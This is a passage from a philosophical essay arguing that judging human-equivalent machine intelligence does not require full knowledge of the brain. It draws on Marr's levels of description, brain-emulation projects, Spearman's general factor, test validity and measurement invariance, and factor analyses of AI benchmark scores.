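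Block also denies that intelligent machines must think as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' mental processes are very different from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they are not intelligent. His argument excludes one bad way of producing behaviour and leaves many others open, so a tester who accepts it needs to know enough about how the machine works to exclude the bad ways.

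Maudlin seems to require more, since he says that others must produce their behaviour "in appropriately similar ways". If so, the standard is organisational equivalence, and a tester also needs to know something about how people think. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment that provided some of this knowledge, in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident answer. The researchers did not need brain scans to find this difference in how people and models reached their judgements.

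Richardson and colleagues try to make such comparisons systematic. They think that requiring a brain and a computer to follow the same step-by-step procedure is too strict, and that requiring only the same outputs is too lenient. As a middle standard, they propose comparing seven features of how a problem-solver works, all of which they say researchers can observe in people and machines. The features include making and revising attempts, recognising when a problem is badly posed, and changing course when the material proves hard to work with. Some of the others, such as answerability to other people and the way practice gradually shapes a practitioner, seem to describe a good career more than conditions for intelligence. Someone who saw the answer to a puzzle at once would show few of the seven features, but we would not think them less intelligent. Whether or not the list is right, researchers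 can make the comparison using existing psychology.

A critic who still insists on full knowledge of the brain has to explain how people recognise intelligence in one another without it. The natural explanation is Maudlin's, that we rely on what we share with other people, but a critic who accepts it gives up the demand for full knowledge. That knowledge would also leave open the most important question, whether the machine is reasoning or looking up its replies. In Block's example, programmers make a machine imitate a character such as Aunt Bertha. A scientist who understood every neuron in her head would still have to investigate the machine to find out which it was doing.

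A language model is in some ways easier to investigate than a person. Researchers can read every number in the model when its developers allow it, run the same input a thousand times, and switch off one component to see what changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such methods add evidence about what information a model represents and how the model uses it, whereas evidence from behaviour alone is often brittle and hard to interpret. The methods are still far from fully explaining any large model, and anyone who wants to certify one has good reason to worry about that. But premise 3 is about knowledge of the brain, so gaps in our knowledge of the machine don't support it.

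## How much knowledge of the brain is needed

According to premise 3, only full knowledge of the human brain can supply the criteria for human-equivalence. The closest published arguments are more about building machines than testing them. Their central claim is that engineers must understand the brain before they can make anything as intelligent as a person, and one includes the further claim that nobody will ever understand it well enough. If engineers did need that understanding, the brain would also be the natural place to look for criteria.

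### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by about 2045 machines would far exceed human intelligence, an event he called the singularity. In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that faster hardware would not be enough. The singularity would also require much better software, and writing it would take "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011).

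Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage quoted in Arnold Kling's blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain with computer memory. Memory consists of billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands the rest. But evolution and the environment have shaped each circuit in the brain individually, and the closer neuroscientists look, the more variation they find.

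AI Impacts identifies three routes to human-level software in the article: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Only the first requires anything like the knowledge that premise 3 demands, and the last need not involve the brain at all. Allen and Greaves thought that working from scratch would also be slow, because AI research was far from the goal and had a complexity brake of its own. Their forecast is about the speed of AI research and doesn't make neuroscience a requirement. AI Impacts adds that the article supports its forecasts too little for anyone to evaluate them.

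Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen and Greaves supposed. If every circuit had its own design, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the design comes from the genome, which by his count holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. So most of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come from repeated patterns or from experience, and AI systems can learn from experience too.

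Kurzweil seems right that the recipe for a brain is fairly short, but a short recipe can be very hard to understand. A Turing machine is the simplest kind of theoretical computer, and the complete rules for one with five internal states and two symbols fit in 46 bits. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked, in effect, how long such machines can run before they stop. Nobody proved the answer for five states until 2024. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* quotes a reply in which Kurzweil makes a better point in passing, that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

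### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Allen and Greaves, because they think human-level AI will always be impossible. They first argued this in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), on the grounds that a machine with general intelligence would have to master human dialogue, and that nobody can model dialogue mathematically, partly because people use language in endlessly varied ways. They wrote that no dialogue system had come close. By 2026 Jones and Bergen's judges could not reliably tell some language models from people, although fifteen minutes of chat is a much easier test than the one Landgrebe and Smith had in mind.

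Their book makes a broader argument about the brain. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets it out in nine steps, of which these are the most important:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system.
2. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
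3. The human brain is a complex system, and nobody can make a predictive model of a complex system.

Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Simon (2023) explains that, in Landgrebe and Smith's terms, the predictions would have to be accurate enough for the task at hand, but not perfect. Landgrebe and Smith think even this is out of reach. One of their main reasons is that complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that averages over many cases can differ from what happens in a single case over time.

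*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth either grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. The average growth factor across players is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 per round, a gain of 5%. But the growth factor for one player over many rounds is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player who wins exactly half the rounds has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

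They apply the same idea to machine learning. A network learns by reducing its average error on n training examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to example xᵢ, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A low average error is a reliable guide to future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations that don't, so good results in training guarantee nothing.

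Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but people don't have one either. They say that human brains respond adequately to such situations without preparation, so a physical system can do it. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it with a line of arithmetic. They answer that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then non-ergodicity alone can't make the brain impossible to model.

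Some critics reply with David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would in principle include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good answer, since an engineer can't use a simulation that nobody could set up, but it only counts against copying a brain particle by particle.

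Rapaport therefore disputes the first step. He says the goal is "not to recreate the human brain" but to make something functionally equivalent to it. In his usage, one system *simulates* another if it computes the same function by any method, and *emulates* it if it also uses the same process. Suppose two teachers alphabetize exam papers. One inserts each paper into its place in a growing pile, and the other first makes a separate pile for each letter. They simulate each other, because they end with the same pile, but neither emulates the other. Rapaport thinks simulation is enough for most AI research, and that a machine only has to get within the range of human ability. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

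Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith move from "no known mathematics can model this" to "no mathematics could" without a proof. They do accept that partial models of complex systems exist and count language models among them. So the disagreement is largely about whether a machine with only a partial model can cope with new situations, which people can investigate by testing one in such situations.

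Landgrebe and Smith's position is also hard to reconcile with premise 3. They define intelligence as responding adequately to unfamiliar situations without preparation, and they hold that nobody can model the brain. If a criterion for intelligence required full knowledge of the brain, they couldn't have one.

### Marr's levels of description

Rapaport's distinction resembles an older one by the British neuroscientist David Marr, who thought scientists need to describe a system like the brain at several levels. The highest is the task, meaning what the system computes and why. Below that is the algorithm, the steps by which it does so. The lowest is the physical realisation, in neurons or transistors for example. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) described four levels, but the three-level version became standard.

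One of his examples, in *Vision* (1982), is an early stage of sight. The task is to calculate

∇²G ∗ I,

where I is the image, G blurs it slightly, and ∇² picks out places where brightness changes abruptly. Take a row of six dots with brightness 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, and leave out the blurring. For each of the four inner dots, add the brightness of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own. The results are 0, 6, −6, 0, and the change from positive to negative marks the edge between dark and light. Marr believed that the retina does roughly this calculation, at least in part, and an engineer at Hughes Research Laboratories built a silicon chip that does it too. The retina and the chip have the same description at the level of the task, though one consists of cells and the other of silicon.

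Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, explains that he came to this view after research on single neurons disappointed him. Neuroscientists had found hand detectors, cells in the visual system that responded to the sight of a hand, but this "certainly did not allow us to program one". Similarly, nobody could use his own theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, to program a mechanical arm, even if the theory was correct.

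Performance equivalence should be judged at the level of the task, organisational equivalence at the level of the algorithm, and physical equivalence at the level of the hardware. Marr thought the theory of the task was fairly independent of the other levels, because it depends only on the problem to be solved. The algorithm depends partly on the hardware. If he was right, researchers can state what a machine must do to match a person without knowing how neurons do it.

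But Marr wanted the highest level to include an exact account of the problem the visual system solves, not just a list of things people can do. He describes how researchers badly underestimated this problem until they tried to program computers to find edges. Nobody has a comparable account of general intelligence, so a defender of premise 3 could reasonably complain that testers don't really know what they are testing. But Marr didn't think more recordings from neurons would fix that. He moved to an artificial intelligence laboratory because he thought the best way to learn what is difficult about seeing was to try to make a machine do it.

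### A microprocessor with no secrets

Marr mentions that someone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer probably could not tell what those elements were doing. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a broader version of this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

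Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The team used this wiring diagram to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. No neuroscientist has anything like this for a brain. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

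One of their methods was to remove transistors one at a time and see whether each game would still start, much as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damage to part of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. These are parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, which that game happened to need. But a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they were the Donkey Kong transistors or the Space Invaders transistors.

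An analysis of the wiring diagram grouped the transistors into several types according to their connections. Some groups corresponded to real functions, such as storing information. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a complicated mixture of local and overall layout. Jonas and Kording also studied the activity of single transistors, the relationships between transistors, and recordings of the whole chip. They found structure, some of it surprisingly similar to what neuroscientists find in brains. But they did not find what engineering students learn about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and fetches the next one.

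Brains differ from chips in ways that might make these methods work better on brains. Evolution had no reason to arrange neurons like the parts of a processor, and neuroscientists have identified what some single neurons respond to. The choice of games also made the task harder, and Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one simple operation. But the chip is far smaller than a brain, it behaves identically every time, and they could do any experiment on it. At the least, their results are a warning that scientists could have complete data about a brain and still not understand how it works.

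Understanding a system wouldn't settle what counts as equivalent to it either, and this chip is a good example because engineers do understand it. Many people now play the same games on a phone, with a program that imitates the original console. A player who wants to relive an evening in 1981 will consider the phone equivalent to the console if the game looks and feels the same. Someone making a replacement part for a broken console won't, because a part has to fit the socket and produce the right voltages at the right times. They could both know everything about the chip and still disagree, because they want different things from it.

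### Building without understanding

Steven Byrnes's forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* centers on the same gap between function and mechanism. He gives the example of a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Biologists know how these neurons connect, but after decades of work they still can't fully explain how the circuit works. Yet the circuit only produces a steady rhythm, which Byrnes says he could program in one line of code.

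Byrnes generalises from this example that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write ordinary code that does the same thing. He is most confident about the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he thinks learns patterns and uses them to choose actions in a fairly uniform way. He is less confident about instincts, because an instinct might help an animal in 500 kinds of situation and harm it in another 499, in which case there would be no simple explanation of what it is for. He suggests that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm, because researchers know which human abilities they want to explain.

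The lobster example makes the task look easier than it is, because a steady rhythm is simple to specify. Nobody has managed to write down the rules for a good conversation. Byrnes assumes that the useful part of what a circuit does can't be very complicated, but for language it may be extremely complicated, since speakers rely on an enormous number of facts and habits.

Developers of neural networks avoid this problem by using training to find the network's settings instead of writing the rules themselves. Landgrebe and Smith point out that mathematicians have proved only that a large enough network can represent any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. The proof doesn't show that training will find the right settings. Developers trained networks anyway and learned from the results what training could do.

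People have also used artificial evolution to build things that they don't understand. In a 1996 experiment that Byrnes describes, the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a programmable chip to tell two tones apart, by repeatedly varying candidates and keeping the ones that did best. The final circuit used only 37 logic gates, which hardly seems enough for the task, and it exploited physical quirks of the chip. Thompson could tell that the circuit worked without understanding how, because he could play it the tones. But it behaved differently on other chips of the same model, which shows the risk of relying on a test under one set of conditions.

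AI has since reached abilities that would have been surprising from such methods in 2011. Byrnes mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a pattern that nobody had explained after 150 years of intense effort. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and an outside mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof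 isn't evidence of what Claude can do alone. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of mathematical ability at the level of leading researchers, which Claude's developers produced without a complete theory of how a mathematician's brain works.

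This is also a problem for Landgrebe and Smith, who predicted on 9 October 2026 that fair tests would show machines failing on sequences of text absent from their training material. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before November, so Claude's training material can't have contained a proof to copy. They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a playground or a battlefield, and that their argument is mainly about open environments. That would narrow their claim to one about which abilities machines will lack. In mathematics, at least, people can build human-level ability without full knowledge of the brain. Anyone who thinks some other ability does require that knowledge needs to explain why that ability is different.

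Language models got a great deal from human brains, since they learned from text that people wrote, but their developers didn't need to know how brains had produced it. Allen and Greaves don't seem to have considered this possibility, which is somewhere between duplicating a brain and starting from scratch.

### What a brain emulation would have to keep

Brain emulation depends more than other approaches on knowledge of the brain. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure. Supporters hope to copy a brain without first understanding how it thinks, just as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

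Allen and Greaves doubted that this would work. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, they say that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also need to know how the parts function together. They add that hundreds of attempts to simulate groups of neurons had run into the same difficulty. Hanson replies that you need such understanding only to decide which details to leave out, so you don't need it if you can keep them all. A recording of a song reproduces the music for listeners even if nobody who made it understands music.

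Hanson's reply is correct in principle, but nobody could keep every detail of a brain with 10²⁶ particles. The comparison with a song also makes emulation seem easier than it is, because a recording only has to play back what already happened, while an emulation has to respond to things that never happened to the original brain. A film of a chess game shows the moves a player made but not how she would have answered different moves from her opponent.

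So anyone building an emulator has to choose which details to keep. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how they affect one another. Jonas and Kording list some of what is missing, including the chemical signals that each connection uses, the types of channel that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and how each connection responds to voltage. Byrnes suspects that evolution has also made use of stranger effects, such as mechanical stress on cell membranes. Hanson is more optimistic. He argues that brains exist to process signals, and that any good signal processor has to keep its signals separate from most of the other physical processes inside it. If so, an emulator could safely leave out those processes, though experiments would have to show which ones they are.

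Work on animals suggests that knowing the wiring alone is not enough. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In 2023, researchers at Princeton reported activating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording how others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to. By 2025, simulated worms could wriggle realistically, but none reproduced everything a real worm does.

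In 2024, an international consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Maps that also covered the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, followed in 2025. One team used the brain's wiring to build a simple model in which all the neurons follow the same basic rule for firing. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. This is impressive for such a crude model, but it covers only a small part of what a fly does.

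Mouse researchers are further from a whole brain. In 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or about a five-hundredth of its brain. The mapped tissue contains some 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched videos. These recordings are especially useful for emulation, because researchers can compare them with a model's activity.

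### Checking an emulation

Suppose a laboratory announces an emulation of a particular fly. Checking that the model has the right neurons and connections would only show that the staff had copied what they chose to measure. To find out whether they had left out something important, they would have to run the emulation and compare it with the fly. They could stimulate the same neurons in both, and connect the emulation to a simulated body to see whether it walked, groomed and fed as the fly did. These comparisons should include situations the staff hadn't used to build the model, because they may have adjusted the model until it matched the fly in the situations they did use.

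Even a good emulation would never match a fly's brain exactly, because the brain doesn't respond the same way twice. Suppose that touching an antenna makes a certain neuron fire 20 times on average, and the count typically varies by about 4 from one touch to the next. If the emulated neuron fires 22 times on average, its error is smaller than the fly's own variation, and the laboratory might reasonably accept it. But small errors in the same direction in each of 140,000 neurons could together make the emulated fly walk in circles. The laboratory therefore needs to set equivalence margins for behaviour as well as for single neurons.

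Small errors may also grow. If a difference between the emulation and the fly doubled every 50 milliseconds, it would be about a million times larger after one second, or 20 doublings. The rate is invented, but if anything like it happens in real brains, even an excellent emulation would soon stop matching the fly moment by moment. The laboratory would then have to compare general patterns, such as how often the fly turns left and what makes it stop eating. Someone would have to decide which patterns matter and how closely they must match.

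The microprocessor simulation also needed this kind of check, although its makers had the complete wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording cite the simulation's ability to run classic video games as evidence that the reconstruction was accurate enough.

An emulation of a human being would be harder to judge, because people would disagree more about what it had to preserve. A neurologist studying a woman's epilepsy might be satisfied if the emulation had seizures under the same conditions as she did, even if it couldn't remember her wedding. Her husband would probably want it to remember the wedding, which he could check by asking it questions.

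## Human intelligence tests and whether they carry over to machines

For more than a century, psychologists have tested people's intelligence by asking them questions, though they still don't fully understand the brain or agree on a theory of intelligence. If their tests do measure intelligence, then a usable criterion for human intelligence doesn't require a complete neuroscience, and premise 3 is wrong about people. Whether the same tests work on machines is harder to establish.

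### Binet's scale and Spearman's general factor

In the early 1900s, the French authorities wanted a fair way to identify children who needed special teaching. The psychologist Alfred Binet had already tried measuring pupils' heads, but gave up because the best and worst pupils often differed by only about a millimetre. In 1905 he and the physician Théodore Simon published thirty short tasks, such as repeating digits and comparing weights. Head size is a crude substitute for knowledge of the brain, but Binet made progress only after he began testing what children could do.

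Their 1908 revision arranged the tasks by age. A task belonged at age five if most five-year-olds could do it and most younger children could not. A typical three-year-old could point to her nose, eyes and mouth, and a typical five-year-old could copy a square and count four coins. An eight-year-old who could do only the tasks up to age six was performing like a typical six-year-old.

Binet and Simon checked their scale's results against children's progress at school. If the scale worked, pupils who were ahead at school should generally do better than pupils of the same age who were behind. Like the thermoscope, the scale at first roughly agreed with judgements that people already made, and it could then correct some of them. A teacher might think a shy child was slow, for example, and the scale might show that she wasn't.

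Binet thought that good judgement was central to intelligence, but he also wrote that it hardly mattered what the tests were, so long as there were many of them. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman had found a possible reason. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and also at telling musical notes apart. At one preparatory school, classics and French had a correlation of 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even classics and music had a correlation of 0.63. Spearman proposed that one general factor, which he called *g*, contributed to all these results.

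In the simplest version of his idea, the one-factor model, a person's score on test i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢg + εᵢ.

The intercept αᵢ is the expected score of someone whose g is zero. Zero is a point that psychologists choose on the scale, usually the average, and doesn't mean having no intelligence. The loading λᵢ is how many points the expected score rises for each extra unit of g. The error εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, including luck, tiredness and skills that only this test requires.

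The model makes a testable prediction. If the tests share a common scale and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Spearman had six measures, so six loadings had to account for fifteen correlations. For example, loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music predict correlations of 0.72 between classics and mathematics, 0.62 between classics and music, and 0.49 between mathematics and music. Spearman observed 0.70, 0.63 and 0.51. With suitable loadings for the other three measures, the model comes within about 0.06 of all fifteen correlations.

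Spearman's samples were small, but others have found the same pattern in many populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of mental tests. Measures of g from independently constructed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Binet seems to have been right that the choice of tasks doesn't matter much, at least for people.

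None of this proves that g is a single thing inside the head. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a capacity that would explain why the scores go together. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the summary can exist without the capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 250/500 = 0.5. A statistician will then find a strong general factor, although there is no general ability. Other psychologists think abilities help one another grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier for a child to follow a mathematics lesson. Psychologists have not settled which explanation is right.

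### What the scores predict

Intelligence tests help predict how people will do outside the test, whatever g is. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) lists longevity, health, job performance and academic success, but how strongly scores predict these outcomes varies a great deal.

The link between intelligence test scores and later outcomes is strongest for education. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between general intelligence (g) at age 11 and overall performance in national examinations at 16. They derived each measure from many separate results, which removes much of the measurement error, so a single test score and a single exam grade would correlate less.

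Intelligence test scores predict job performance less well than psychologists used to think. An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2024) combined 153 samples from this century, covering about 40,000 workers, and estimated it at 0.22. If someone scores higher than 84% of people on a test that has a correlation of 0.81 with some outcome, our best guess is that she will do better than about 79% of people on that outcome. With a correlation of 0.22, the figure is about 59%.

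These correlations also don't show what causes what. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that an extra year of education raises a person's score by roughly one to five IQ points, so schooling affects the scores that psychologists use to predict success at school.

Even so, a test that predicts examination results five years ahead must be detecting something about children that matters for learning. Psychologists found this out without understanding the children's brains, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3.

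The evidence for what human intelligence tests predict comes only from people. We can usually expect someone who passes the bar exam to know better than to invent a court case. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn against expecting the same of language models that do well on the exam, and mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI. Before anyone relies on a machine's exam result as we would on a person's, somebody has to check that it predicts the same things.

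### What makes a test valid

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow starting point that psychologists could extend as they learned more. If we treated it as a complete definition, premise 3 would be false, because the tests themselves would be the criterion for intelligence.

Accepting Boring's definition would have unacceptable consequences, though. Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* quotes Pinker, a psychologist, as observing that even in the 1970s a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human. Recalling digits is a standard part of intelligence tests, so by Boring's definition, taken literally, those programs were already superhuman in one component of intelligence. The definition also makes it impossible to discover that a test is bad, because if two tests rank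 the same children differently, each correctly measures its own kind of "intelligence".

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered a better account of what justifies the claim that a test measures a construct, an attribute such as intelligence that psychologists infer from behaviour and can't observe directly. They argued that the claim needs support from a network of predictions about how the construct relates to other things. If a test measures children's intelligence, scores should rise with age, agree with the results of quite different tests, and predict how quickly children learn something new. They shouldn't depend much on handwriting. Each prediction that comes true gives us more reason to think that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its designers say it does. If a prediction fails, something is wrong with either the test or the theory behind it.

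A network can start small and improve, and it doesn't have to mention neurons. But it can be circular. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose designers say it measures general intelligence because AI models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't either. The correlations may show only that bigger models with more training do better at everything. The most useful predictions are therefore ones that would probably fail if the test measured something other than intelligence.

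Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden think that no network of correlations is enough. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. Consider shoe size as a test of reading. Among primary-school children it correlates with reading, vocabulary and arithmetic, because all of them increase with age. But learning to read doesn't make anyone's feet grow, so shoe size is not a valid test of reading, however many correlations it has. (Cronbach and Meehl could catch this mistake too, by predicting that shoe size should still go with reading among children of the same age. Borsboom and his colleagues would say that the causal question was the real one all along.)

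The stricter view gives the original argument some of its best support. Thomson's 1,000 small abilities produce the same kind of correlations as a real general ability would. If g is only a summary, it doesn't cause anyone's answers, and an IQ test isn't a valid measure of it in the strict sense. A century of successful prediction can't rule this out. So a defender of premise 3 can say that psychologists don't yet know whether they have measured general intelligence even in people, and therefore can't certify it in a machine. To find out, they would have to learn how people's minds produce the answers, and observing what people can do may not be enough for that.

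I think this is a good argument for wanting a theory of how people solve test problems, but such a theory need not be about the brain.

Borsboom and his colleagues give as one example of a well-founded test a balance beam with weights at different distances from the centre. Suppose there are three weights one step out on the left and two weights two steps out on the right. A young child who only counts weights will say the left side goes down. An older child who multiplies weight by distance gets 3 on the left and 4 on the right, and says the right side goes down. Psychologists can tell which rule a child is using from the pattern of right and wrong answers over a series of such problems. The rule causes the answers, as the strict view requires, and psychologists worked this out from children's mistakes without tracing the neurons involved.

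On the strict view, a test can also be valid before anyone knows that it is. Thermoscopes were valid before anyone had a good theory of heat, and an intelligence test might already be valid although nobody can yet prove it.

### The same score in a person and a machine

A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. Psychologists meet a version of this problem whenever they give a test to a group that it wasn't designed for. They need measurement invariance, which means that the same score indicates the same amount of the attribute in each group. William Meredith's 1993 definition, which Sühr and colleagues use, is in slightly adapted notation

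F(X | g, group) = F(X | g),

where F is the distribution of scores. Once you know someone's g, learning which group they belong to should tell you nothing more about how they are likely to score.

Invariance can fail even between generations of people. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) compared older and newer results on several tests and found that the tests were not invariant over time, so an increase in people's g can't fully explain the rise.

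For a machine the failure can be total. Suppose that a memory test follows

score = 10 + 5g

in people, leaving out error. Someone who scores 30 has a g of (30 − 10)/5 = 4. Now a machine with perfect storage takes the test and scores 30 whatever its g. Its equation is

score = 30 + 0 × g,

which is true for every value of g, so the score says nothing about g. Anyone who put the machine's 30 into the human equation would still get an answer of 4, and nothing in the arithmetic would warn them that it was meaningless.

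Still, the machine did remember the list. That result is enough for someone who wants a system that can store long lists, and for that purpose the machine has at least performance equivalence. Invariance matters when testers treat the score as evidence of a broader ability, such as reasoning or learning a new job.

Something close to this example happened in *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 AI models and compared the results with published human data. One task was to repeat a list of digits. With nine digits, the models got 75% of lists right and people got 33%. But with three digits to repeat backwards, the models got only 61% right and people got 96%. We would expect a person who can repeat nine digits forwards to have no trouble with three backwards. The models could do well on the forward task without being good at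 the backward one because the digits stayed visible in the text they were processing, so they only had to copy them. Hou and colleagues therefore say that these results don't measure the models' memory capacity. They tested only models with publicly available weights, many of them small, so these gaps may not apply to the best current systems.

A model can also get a human-looking score on a personality questionnaire by giving the same answer to every question. These questionnaires often ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and reverse the scoring for some of them. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 for agreeing that it is talkative and 2 for agreeing that it is quiet, which averages 3. Average human scores in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model seems to have an ordinary personality. Sühr and colleagues report that some language models do give nearly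 constant answers.

Testers can look for such problems by checking whether the same questions are hard for people and for machines. If a question is hard for most people but easy for a model, it probably requires something different from each. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models can reproduce much of the human order of difficulty, but how well they do so varies widely between subjects and tests.

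Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may give a reading although the robot has no pulse. This is a fair warning about interpreting the scores, but the recommendation goes too far if the question is human-equivalence, because people and machines have to take the same test to be compared. Giving human tests to machines is also how Hou and colleagues discovered that the digit task worked differently for machines than for people.

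### General factors among AI models

To compare loadings in people and machines, researchers need a sample of machines. Since 2023 several teams have repeated Spearman's analysis with AI models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. Most have found a general factor, often stronger than the human one. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) put the figure at 85% using two public leaderboards, the larger with 1,232 models.

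The answer depends on which models and tests are analysed. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) across 29 models and 27 tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to models changing over time and to benchmark sets that cover too little.

Krakauer looked for changes over time, using published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. One general component accounted for 90% of the variation among these 19 models, partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When he removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. He also compared models of about the same age, and the component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven released between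 March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months.

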